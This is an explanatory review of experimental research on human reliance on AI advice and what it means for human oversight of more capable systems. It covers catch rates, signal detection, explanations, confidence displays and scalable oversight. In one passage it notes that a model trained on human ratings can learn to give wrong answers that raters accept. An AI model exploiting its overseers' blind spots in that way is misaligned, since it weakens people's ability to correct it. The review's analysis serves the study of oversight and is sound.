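# What research on reliance on AI implies for human oversight of more capable systems

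## The argument from reliance experiments to human oversight

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system produces and step in when they judge it wrong or dangerous. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity that aims to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and AI developers count on it in their plans for supervising more capable models. Evidence on how well people do it comes largely from a neighbouring field, the experimental study of reliance on AI, in which researchers give volunteers a machine's advice, some of it wrong, and count how often they follow it. Those experiments supply the first premise of an argument that many plans for human oversight will fail.

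### The reviewer's position

Gaube and colleagues work through a case from radiology in which an AI tool analyses CT scans of the head for acute haemorrhage, or fresh bleeding. The tool highlights suspect regions and estimates the probability of a bleed. A radiologist or emergency doctor looks at the scan, the highlighted region and the probability, and decides, often in a hurry, what to do for the patient.

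Suppose the tool flags a bleed, highlights a bright patch and shows 90%. The doctor can accept or reject that answer, but does not yet know whether it is right. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a pair of experiments on people judging a language model's answers, describes the reviewer's problem as having the output of a system known to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time." The outcome depends on whether the output was right and whether the reviewer accepted it.

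| | Reviewer accepts the output | Reviewer rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) uses these categories, as do most researchers in the field. Wrong outputs include missed bleeds as well as false alarms. A doctor who accepts a wrong all-clear and sends a bleeding patient home has overrelied just as much as one who accepts a false alarm and treats a healthy brain. The bottom row matters most for oversight, particularly the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that end up on its right-hand side.

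*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses a definition of appropriate reliance with two parts: the person can tell right advice from wrong, and acts on that judgment. A radiologist who accepts everything from a tool that happens to be right all morning has demonstrated neither. A person can also meet the first part and fail the second, as when a doctor doubts the patch a tool has highlighted but signs the report anyway. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that overreliance is a behavior, regardless of how the person feels about the system. It gives the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole in it, despite having the expertise to do otherwise.

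The table simplifies a good deal. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Microsoft researchers Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu point out that most studies assume an answer is either fully right or fully wrong, and that somebody knows which. A ten-paragraph summary with one false date fits neither row. Outside the laboratory, nobody may know which row a case belongs in. A hospital's log shows that a doctor approved a report, but not whether the doctor looked at it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, makes the same point about the people who supervise them: a record of approvals alone cannot distinguish real review from rubber-stamping. Experiments are valuable here because the researchers know where the errors are and can count how many the reviewers miss.

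### Misuse, disuse and misplaced trust

The underlying ideas predate modern AI. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley reviewed research on how people use automation and named two opposite failures. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor the machine badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation, which they traced mostly to false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is, so the alarm goes off when nothing is wrong and operators learn to ignore it. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the people who run the system, leaving them only the tasks that weren't automated.

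*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) links misuse of automation to overtrust, which is trust that exceeds what a system can do, and disuse to distrust, which is trust that falls short of it. As examples of overtrust, it cites pilots who failed to take manual control even as the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who relied on a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. As an example of distrust, it cites operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it, since an operator may trust a machine and still lack the time to switch it on.

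They also distinguished trust that matches a system's capability from trust that changes with even small changes in that capability, a property they called resolution. The distinction matters a lot to a reviewer. If a tool is right on 95 scans in 100, a radiologist who believes exactly that has matched trust to capability but still doesn't know which five scans to reject.

### Automation bias and the usual aids

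Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and neglect evidence against it. For example, a doctor who sees nothing wrong on a scan might still order treatment because a tool labels it "bleed, 90%". Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, such as following a wrong alert, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a bleed because the tool raised no alert. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* uses the same division. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, attributes to the bias harms ranging from false legal accusations to death.

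Designers have mainly tried to help reviewers by showing them more about the output. An explanation gives reasons for the output, such as a highlighted patch on a scan or a paragraph of reasoning under a chatbot's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the hope that people who see a bad explanation will scrutinise the answer more closely. For example, if the highlighted patch is plainly a harmless calcium deposit, the radiologist has grounds to overrule the tool.

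A confidence display is a number, word or mark that shows the reviewer how likely the AI is to be right. Examples are the 90% beside the scan and a chatbot's "I am 60% confident that". Reviewers ought to go back to the evidence when the confidence is low and save effort when it is high.

The usefulness of these displays depends on their calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the tool is right. A tool that shows 90% confidence on a hundred scans is calibrated at that level if it is right on about ninety of them. (Lee and See use "calibration" differently, to mean a match between a person's trust and a system's capability.) A well-calibrated display can direct a reviewer to the scans marked 55%, but it cannot show which ten or so of the hundred marked 90% are wrong, because all hundred carry the same figure. The reviewer needs other evidence to find those errors.

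### Deciding with an AI and supervising it

The radiologist in this example has to reach the right diagnosis with the tool's advice and also guard against the tool's failures. Gaube and colleagues put these two jobs in separate layers. In the task layer, a doctor uses the tool to diagnose a patient. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses and a clinical safety officer watches for decline in the tool's performance. The layers describe roles, so the same doctor can fill both by overriding a wrong output for one patient and then reporting the pattern of mistakes to someone who can change or suspend the system.

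*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes people whose contribution a process needs to produce a decision from people who can stop or alter a process that would otherwise run without them. Only the second role counts as oversight, and only if the person has the preparation and capacity to intervene. Someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgement, is therefore part of the process rather than its overseer. Baum and Laux accept that one person often has to hold both roles, but warn that the daily work of running a process can erode the critical distance needed to supervise it.

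A person can make good decisions by relying on an AI and still fail to supervise it. Passi and colleagues quote an example from the researchers Fok and Weld, in which a person has historically been right 60% of the time on some task and the AI 99.999%. A person who is unsure should surely accept the AI's answer, and someone who always does so will be wrong about once in 100,000 cases. This is hard to fault as a way of making decisions, but it is worthless as supervision because the reviewer catches none of the AI's errors, however grave. The harm spreads further when developers train a model on people's ratings, because the model learns to give the wrong answers that raters accept.

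Reliance research has mostly studied decisions rather than oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) points out that researchers have concentrated on giving users enough understanding of a system to improve joint performance, whereas the purpose of oversight is to mitigate risk. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to reduce harm: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and synergy, where person and AI together outperform either alone. Reliance experiments often aim at synergy, but those that record how people respond to wrong advice also measure error detection, so they can be used as evidence about oversight.

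### The argument and what would refute it

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. Explanations and confidence displays rarely raise the catch rate.
2. Plans for overseeing AI need reviewers to catch errors with that kind of help.
3. The laboratory results hold for real reviewers.
4. The difficulty does not shrink as outputs become harder to check.

Therefore the plans fail.

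The argument has a gap. Premise 1 concerns an increase in the catch rate, but a plan works only if the rate is high enough. If reviewers caught nearly every error unaided, the plan would work even if the aids were useless. The argument therefore also requires the assumption that the unaided catch rate is too low, and what counts as too low depends on how much damage one missed error can do.

Repeated experiments would refute premise 1 if people who saw an explanation or a confidence figure rejected more wrong outputs than people who saw the output alone, without also rejecting many more right ones. Outperforming people who work without AI proves little if the AI is simply better than they are. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the ease of going along, so an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.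 A path drawn through a maze does this because anyone can follow it and see whether it runs into a wall, but a paragraph that takes as much effort to read as the original question took to answer does not. On this account, premise 1 is true of many of the aids that designers have tried so far, but would be false of aids that reduce the effort of checking.

To reject premise 2, one would need a plan that limits harm even when no reviewer spots the individual error. A hospital that monitors error statistics and withdraws a failing tool has something like this, although someone must still establish which outputs were errors. A plan could also give its reviewers a different kind of help. Still, premise 2 describes a real proposal. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes to assist human raters with AI, for example by showing them critiques written by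 a model. It also acknowledges that a rater "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which could cancel the benefit of having a human there. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, study reliance because of this risk in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They treat it as part of amplified oversight (often called scalable oversight), which combines people and AI to supervise systems that surpass human experts.

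Premise 3 is needed because the volunteers in reliance experiments seldom do the work in question for a living. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Professionals can check an answer against what they know, are accountable for the outcome, and may learn how a tool tends to behave. If professionals in their ordinary work caught clearly more wrong outputs with explanations or confidence figures than without them, premise 3 would be false. But real work might also make wrong outputs harder to catch than they are in the laboratory. Gaube and colleagues mention long spells of passive monitoring and productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. If those conditions led professionals to catch a smaller share of wrong outputs than novices do, premise 3 would be inaccurate, but the argument would be stronger.

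Premise 4 extends the argument from present systems to more capable ones. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes an irony that helps explain the premise's appeal. Developers build a system to overcome the imperfections of human experts, and those same experts then oversee it. A radiologist who would have missed a bleed is badly placed to notice that the tool has missed it. To refute the premise, researchers would have to compare tasks of rising difficulty, or reviewers at a growing disadvantage to the system, and find that the aids' contribution to the catch rate grows enough to compensate. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account predicts that this contribution will grow as tasks get harder if the aids remain easy to check, just as a drawn path helps a reviewer more in a harder maze so long as the path is still easy to follow. Premise 4 therefore depends on how closely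 diagnoses, legal opinions and large pieces of software resemble mazes, since work that is hard to produce is only sometimes easier to check.

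## Catching errors versus being accurate

To find out whether an aid helps reviewers catch errors, an experimenter has to look at what reviewers do when the AI's output is wrong. Many experimenters instead report accuracy, the share of all final decisions that are correct. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 measured accuracy and 13 measured overreliance. The choice matters because an aid can raise accuracy even while reviewers let more of the AI's errors through.

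### Two rates behind one score

An experimenter needs both the catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer rejects) and the false-rejection rate (the share of correct outputs that a reviewer rejects). Neither means much without the other, since a reviewer can catch every error by rejecting everything.

In an invented example, an AI tool gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. A reviewer who sees only the answers rejects 20% of the right ones and catches 50% of the wrong ones. With an aid, such as a paragraph of reasoning under each answer, the same reviewer rejects 10% of the right ones and catches 30% of the wrong ones.

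| | Right outputs rejected | Errors caught | Errors passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer without the aid** | 180 | 50 | 50 | 77% |
| **Reviewer with the aid** | 90 | 30 | 70 | 84% |
| **Someone who accepts everything** | 0 | 0 | 100 | 90% |

With the aid, the reviewer's accuracy rises by seven points, but the reviewer also misses 20 more errors. Someone who accepts every answer without reading it is even more accurate, yet catches no errors.

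This happens because right outputs outnumber wrong ones nine to one:

accuracy = 0.9 × (1 − false-rejection rate) + 0.1 × catch rate

Cutting the false-rejection rate by ten points adds nine points to accuracy, while cutting the catch rate by 20 points takes away only two. (The formula treats every rejected error as a correct final decision. That is fair for yes-or-no answers, but a reviewer who rejects a faulty legal memo still has to find out what it should have said.)

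Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that an aid can raise accuracy merely by making people accept more of the AI's recommendations. The reviewer in the example rejects 23% of all answers without the aid and 12% with it. If the reviewer had chosen which answers to reject at random, without reading any of them, accuracy would still have risen from 71.6% to 80.4%, a bigger gain than the one in the table.

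### Sensitivity and the threshold for rejecting

Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of thing apart from their readiness to report one of them. A reviewer is trying to detect wrong outputs, and finds each output suspicious to some degree. Wrong outputs seem more suspicious on average, but some errors look fine and some right answers look odd. The reviewer rejects an output when their suspicion exceeds a certain threshold.

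Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart the two kinds are. In the simplest model, impressions from right and wrong outputs form two bell curves of equal width, and *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines d′ as the distance between their means in standard deviations. At zero, the person cannot tell them apart at all. Researchers calculate it from the two rates:

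d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-rejection rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 20% becomes −0.84. Without the aid, the reviewer's d′ is 0 − (−0.84), or 0.84. With the aid, it is −0.52 − (−1.28), or 0.76. The threshold, usually measured as minus half the sum of the same two z values, rises from 0.42 to 0.90. With the aid, then, the reviewer is slightly worse at telling wrong answers from right ones and much more reluctant to reject any answer.

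If d′ had stayed at 0.84 while the false-rejection rate fell to 10%, the catch rate would have fallen from 50% to 33%. The shift of threshold therefore accounts for 17 of the 20 points lost, and the drop in sensitivity for the other three. With only 100 wrong outputs in the sample, chance could easily produce a drop in d′ that small.

A reviewer with a d′ of 0.84 could produce any of the following results on the same 1,000 answers, depending on the threshold.

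| False-rejection rate | Catch rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 72% | 61% |
| 20% | 50% | 77% |
| 10% | 33% | 84% |
| 5% | 21% | 88% |

Telling this reviewer to be stricter would therefore raise the catch rate, but the reviewer would also reject more right answers. To catch 90% of the errors, the reviewer would have to reject about 67% of the right answers. Catching many more errors without rejecting more right answers takes higher sensitivity, so an aid that merely makes people suspicious does not refute the premise that aids rarely help.

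Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply this theory to human oversight. They argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors. They ask separately what affects people's sensitivity and what affects their response bias, the tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. The relevant factors may lie in the task, the system or the person. They also extend the approach to unfair outputs, where somebody must first choose a standard of fairness. If a hiring tool's shortlist is fair by one standard and unfair by another, an overseer who rejects it makes a false rejection under the first standard and catches an error under the second.

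Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer must have access to the relevant cues, notice them, and interpret them correctly. A radiologist who never receives the original scan has no cue to work with, whatever their threshold. They add that interpretation depends partly on prior beliefs and on the perceived downsides of errors and interventions. An overseer's threshold can therefore change without any change in the evidence.

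*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found that showing people an AI's recommendations changed the mix of mistakes they made, while their overall accuracy stayed about the same. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some also saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to declare a theme present than people who worked without AI. Those who could explore the evidence with the AI's help but saw no recommendation had roughly the same threshold as people without AI. Knowing more about the task was associated with higher sensitivity but had no effect on the threshold. Because participants were looking for themes rather than AI errors, the experiment doesn't measure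 how often people catch AI errors.

An aid could also shift the threshold towards rejection. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models act as the overseers, contrasts two hypotheses about showing a reviewer the steps behind a recommendation. Steps that look convincingly rigorous might lower sensitivity, making errors harder to catch. Or a longer list of steps might give the reviewer more to doubt and increase rejections of correct work, without necessarily changing sensitivity.

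The theory separates sensitivity from threshold by assuming bell curves of equal width, which is doubtful if some errors are glaring and others invisible. The formula for d′ also fails when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%. The usual correction, which *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) describes, replaces a rate of zero with 0.5 divided by the number of trials. Applying it separately to the 100 wrong and 900 right answers gives the person who accepts everything unread a d′ of about 0.68, not far below the 0.76 of the reviewer with the aid. This apparent skill comes entirely from the unequal numbers of right and wrong answers, so anyone reporting d′ should also report the two raw rates.

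### Measuring reliance from a first answer

Neither the catch rate nor d′ shows whether the AI changed the reviewer's mind. A doctor who rejects a false alarm may have weighed the advice and judged it wrong, or may have been sure from the start. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer both before and after seeing the advice. The researchers then calculate two shares, using only the cases where the first answer and the advice disagree.

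- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

A perfect score is 100% on both. Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 200 volunteers who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was right on 86% of such reviews, but the researchers selected 16 reviews so that its advice was wrong on half of them. People who saw only the advice had a relative AI reliance of 30% and a relative self-reliance of 72%. For people who also saw which words had influenced the AI, relative AI reliance was 39%, a difference on the edge of statistical significance, and relative self-reliance was 69%, which was not significantly different.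 Final accuracy was 54% in one group and 56% in the other. The highlighted words seem to have helped people accept good advice but done little to help them resist bad advice. The researchers could not have learned this from the accuracy figures alone, because they were nearly equal.

Relative self-reliance can make oversight look better than it is, because it can be high when the catch rate is low. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, and a reviewer working alone would have got 40 of those cases right. If the reviewer keeps the right answer in 28 of the 40, relative self-reliance is 70%. The catch rate is 28%, unless the reviewer also spots errors in the other 60 cases after seeing the advice. Relative self-reliance excludes those 60 because the reviewer and the AI made the same mistake, but these are the errors that a supervisor with the same blind spots as the AI would miss. This way of measuring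 reliance also scores different people on different cases. A more skilled reviewer starts out wrong mostly on hard cases, so their relative AI reliance score is based on a harder set than a beginner's.

The measure works only where people give a first answer before seeing the AI's advice. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions involve no independent human judgement before the advice arrives, and that people may anchor on their own first guess. Someone reviewing a ten-page legal memo, for example, is unlikely to write their own first. Asking for a first answer may also change the behaviour under study. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI that got steadily worse.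 In the last block of ten, every recommendation was wrong, so accuracy there equals the catch rate. It was 65% for participants who saw the recommendation at once and 52% for those who had to give their own answer first. Each group had only 24 members, and the researchers had predicted the opposite result, so the size of the gap deserves little weight. But a catch rate measured with a first answer may not hold for reviewers who work without one.

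### A system that is right 99% of the time

If the tool in the invented example improves until 990 of its 1,000 answers are right, and the reviewer's two rates stay the same, accuracy is 79.7% without the aid and 89.4% with it. Accepting every answer gives 99%. A reviewer who never rejects a right answer scores between 99%, if they catch no errors, and 100%, if they catch them all. The catch rate can now change accuracy by at most one percentage point, so accuracy measures almost only false rejections.

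Measuring the catch rate directly is also difficult, because there are only ten errors. A 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 24% to 76% if the reviewer catches five, and from about 11% to 60% if the reviewer catches three. These intervals overlap so much that nobody could tell from one such batch whether the aid had done harm.

Testers can get more errors by planting them. They add outputs they know to be wrong to the reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer rejects. Estimating a catch rate r to within ±m with 95% confidence requires roughly 1.96² × r(1 − r) / m² planted errors. The table gives this number for a catch rate near 50%, and the number of ordinary outputs that would naturally contain as many errors.

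| Margin at 95% confidence | Wrong outputs needed | Ordinary outputs, if 10% are wrong | Ordinary outputs, if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | 970 | 9,700 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 3,850 | 38,500 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 10,680 | 106,800 |

Comparing catch rates with and without the aid takes more wrong outputs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 30%, a tester needs about 93 wrong outputs in each condition. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% with the same probability takes roughly 1,565 in each. Where a single missed error would be a disaster, the tester may want to show that reviewers miss no more than one in 100. That takes 299 planted errors, and the reviewers have to catch all of them.

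These figures assume that each error is an independent trial, which understates the margin of error when a few people each review many errors. If ten reviewers each see 40 planted errors, and 5% of the variation in results comes from differences between reviewers, the 400 errors carry about as much information as 136 independent ones. The margin of error is then about eight points rather than five.

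Planting errors also changes the reviewers' job. If a tester hides 385 errors among 1,000 outputs, more than a third of the queue is wrong, and reviewers who notice will start rejecting more. Limiting planted errors to one per hundred outputs would require a queue of 38,500. Experimenters have usually accepted the distortion. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, showed people advice that was wrong half the time. Their participants saw errors far more often than users of the same tool would, and people may pay less attention when errors are rare. Planted errors must also resemble real ones, and in live work somebody has to remove any that reviewers miss before they reach a patient or a customer.

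Regulators will face the same difficulty. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether an organisation meets the AI Act's oversight requirements. An auditor can use a checklist that covers, for instance, whether there is a stop button and whether staff have heard of automation bias. Or researchers can watch overseers at work and record whether they detect wrong outputs and override them. The checklist is cheap, but an organisation may pass it even if its oversight doesn't work. Observation takes money and expertise, its results may not apply to other settings, and it might need repeating after each update to the system.

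### When accuracy is the right measure

If all mistakes are equally harmful, a hospital manager could rightly reply that patients need correct diagnoses and that it doesn't matter to them who catches the errors. In the original example, the reviewer and tool together make 230 mistakes without the aid and 160 with it, so the aid is an improvement. But accepting all of the tool's answers produces only 100 mistakes, so by the same reasoning the manager should remove the reviewer.

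Maximizing accuracy can also mean catching very few errors. The model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) implies that when an AI is more accurate than the person it advises, final decisions become more accurate if that person accepts its advice more readily. For the invented reviewer, with a d′ of 0.84 and a tool that is right 90% of the time, accuracy is highest at a threshold where the reviewer catches between one and two of the 100 errors. Accuracy is then 90.03%, barely above what the tool achieves alone.

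Even so, researchers often judge oversight by accuracy. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight could count as successful if the person and AI together outperform the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the person alone. Definitions of oversight, including that of Gaube and colleagues, tend to refer to risk or harm instead. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), looks at whether oversight improves outcomes by preventing or mitigating harm, but it also considers the overall quality of decisions.

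An aid can increase both accuracy and harm when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. In pill dispensing, according to *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, a false alarm may cause a minor disruption, whereas a miss could lead to a dispensing error. Suppose the 1,000 answers say whether a bottle contains the right pills. Rejecting a right answer costs $20 of a pharmacist's time, and accepting a wrong one costs $200 on average. The mistakes cost $13,600 without the aid (180 × $20 + 50 × $200) and $15,800 with it (90 × $20 + 70 × $200). The aid therefore raises accuracy by seven percentage points but also raises costs by 16%, though accepting every answer would cost even more, at $20,000.

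The result of this calculation depends on the ratio between the harm of a passed error and the harm of a false rejection, here ten to one. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) derives the best threshold for rejecting from that ratio, the frequency of the thing to be detected, and the person's sensitivity. If a recheck always finds the truth, the best of the invented pharmacy's four policies depends on how many false rejections are as bad as one passed error.

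| Cheapest policy | If the system is right 90% of the time | If the system is right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | Below 3 | Below 33 |
| Review with the aid | 3 to 4.5 | 33 to 49.5 |
| Review without the aid | 4.5 to 14.4 | 49.5 to 158.4 |
| Recheck everything | Above 14.4 | Above 158.4 |

The manager's case therefore gets stronger as systems improve. If a passed error is ten times as bad as a false rejection, the pharmacy does best to accept everything from a tool that is right 99% of the time. At that accuracy, human review is worth having only if a passed error is at least 33 times as bad as a false rejection, and the lost catches outweigh the aid's convenience only if it is about 50 times as bad. Plenty of errors are that serious, such as a fatal dose or a security hole in software that runs a hospital.

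A related weakness of the catch rate is that it counts a misspelt name and a fatal dose equally. A reviewer who catches 90 typing mistakes and misses ten overdoses has a catch rate of 90%. Where errors differ this much in severity, testers need a separate rate for the severe ones. Severe errors are usually the rarest, so testers will have to insert most of them deliberately.

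## What explanations and confidence displays do to error detection

By 2020, several experiments had shown that people make better decisions with an AI that explains its answers than alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in almost all of these experiments, the AI alone would have done better still. In one, volunteers guessing people's income bracket were right 65% of the time alone and 73% of the time with the AI, but the AI alone was right 75% of the time.

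### Explanations from older systems

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI and the people were about equally good. Participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 crowd workers and, after screening, kept about 100 for each version of each task. They paid participants for right answers and, in the review tasks, added a bonus for scoring above 90%, a score nobody could reach by copying the AI.

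Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and a confidence figure, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the LSAT questions, it was a sentence or two, written by a person, arguing for the AI's answer. The experiment therefore measures what an explanation adds to a recommendation with a confidence figure, not to a recommendation alone.

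Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the recommendation and confidence figure, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. But these averages conceal two opposite changes. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, people who saw reasons for the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, because they accepted more of its answers of both kinds. For the beer reviews, this means that the highlighting lowered the catch rate. (On an LSAT question, a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and choose another wrong one, so accuracy understates the catch rate.)

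Accuracy still did not significantly improve when one of the researchers picked out the telling phrases by hand. This makes it less likely that poor explanations were to blame, although participants in a pilot had complained about their quality.

The book reviews were an exception. Highlighting the reasons for the AI's verdict on them improved people's performance on its mistakes by 5%. Bansal and colleagues offer as a possible explanation that most people could judge those reviews correctly without help. Participants also learned after every review whether they had been right, so a few glaring AI mistakes may have taught them to be wary. The AI made only eight mistakes in each set of reviews and seven on the LSAT questions, so a different selection of mistakes might have changed the results on any of the tasks.

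*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Neither explanations nor confidence displays significantly changed these results. Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers might want to shift their attention to other things, such as how to divide work between people and AI.

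This is good evidence that explanations and confidence displays do not reliably improve overall performance, but weaker evidence about error detection, because the catch rate can fall while overall performance stays the same. The meta-analysis also estimates the effect of these aids across experiments that differ in many other ways. The results varied far more than chance would explain, and Vaccaro and colleagues say they had too few studies to detect whether, for instance, explanations help only with some kinds of AI.

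The collection ends in June 2023, so its experiments also predate current language models. About 85% of the results come from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. A classifier that highlights a few words gives a very different kind of explanation from a chatbot that writes a fluent paragraph defending its answer.

### Explanations and sources from language models

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested supporting paragraphs and source links on 308 American adults. Each person answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with the help of a fictitious language model called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Half of the answers were wrong, though participants didn't know this.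 Each answer came alone, with a paragraph of supporting detail, with three links to sources, or with both the paragraph and the links.

The table shows how often people rejected Theta's answers. The last two columns give sensitivity and threshold, calculated from Kim and colleagues' averages using the earlier formulas.

| What people saw with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold |
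|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| **Explanation** | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| **Sources** | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| **Explanation and sources** | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The negative sensitivity in the top row means people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so participants' hunches tended to be wrong. We therefore can't infer much from the low catch rates about how people would do on ordinary questions, but we can still compare the rows.

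Explanations made people more willing to accept Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. People became slightly better at telling the two apart, but their threshold for rejecting an answer also rose, and the catch rate fell from 21.8% to 17.2%. Taken alone, that fall could easily be chance, on a rough calculation that treats the 308 responses in each condition as independent. The evidence is stronger that explanations raised agreement overall, and there was no sign that they did so only for right answers.

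With source links but no explanation, people rejected more wrong answers and fewer right ones. The share of wrong answers they caught rose by ten percentage points, which is hard to attribute to chance, but they still accepted 68% of wrong answers. When an explanation was added to the sources, the catch rate fell back to 23.1%.

A developer who looked only at accuracy might choose the wrong design. Suppose people kept the same rejection rates with a model that was right 90% of the time. Their accuracy would be 63% with the bare answer, 69% with sources, 72% with an explanation and 74% with both. Accuracy would be higher with the explanation than with sources, even though people caught nearly twice as many errors with sources. Kim and colleagues similarly warn that when a model is much more accurate than its users, showing sources alone can lead to lower overall accuracy than showing sources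 with an explanation.

Of the 308 participants, 189 clicked on none of the source links. When Theta was wrong, people gave the right answer 37% of the time if they had clicked and 24% if they hadn't. More careful people may have clicked more often, so we can't tell from this comparison how much reading the sources helped. All of the links were real and most were accurate, whereas AI search tools sometimes cite pages that don't exist or don't support their answers.

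Contradictions in the explanations also helped people catch wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts about half of them there. People rejected 30.3% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation and 16.7% of those that came with a consistent one. However, the contradictions arose by accident in only three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons. Contradictions would also help less with a model that is still wrong but contradicts itself less often.

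*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), an earlier and much smaller fact-checking experiment, found a similar pattern, according to Kim and colleagues, with explanations increasing reliance on wrong answers and inconsistencies reducing it. People who had AI-written explanations or retrieved passages were also overconfident when they misjudged a claim, with average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

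*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) more directly separated people's confidence in AI answers from their discrimination, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The study showed 301 participants questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. It measured discrimination by the AUC, which is how often a participant gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who always tells right answers from wrong ones.

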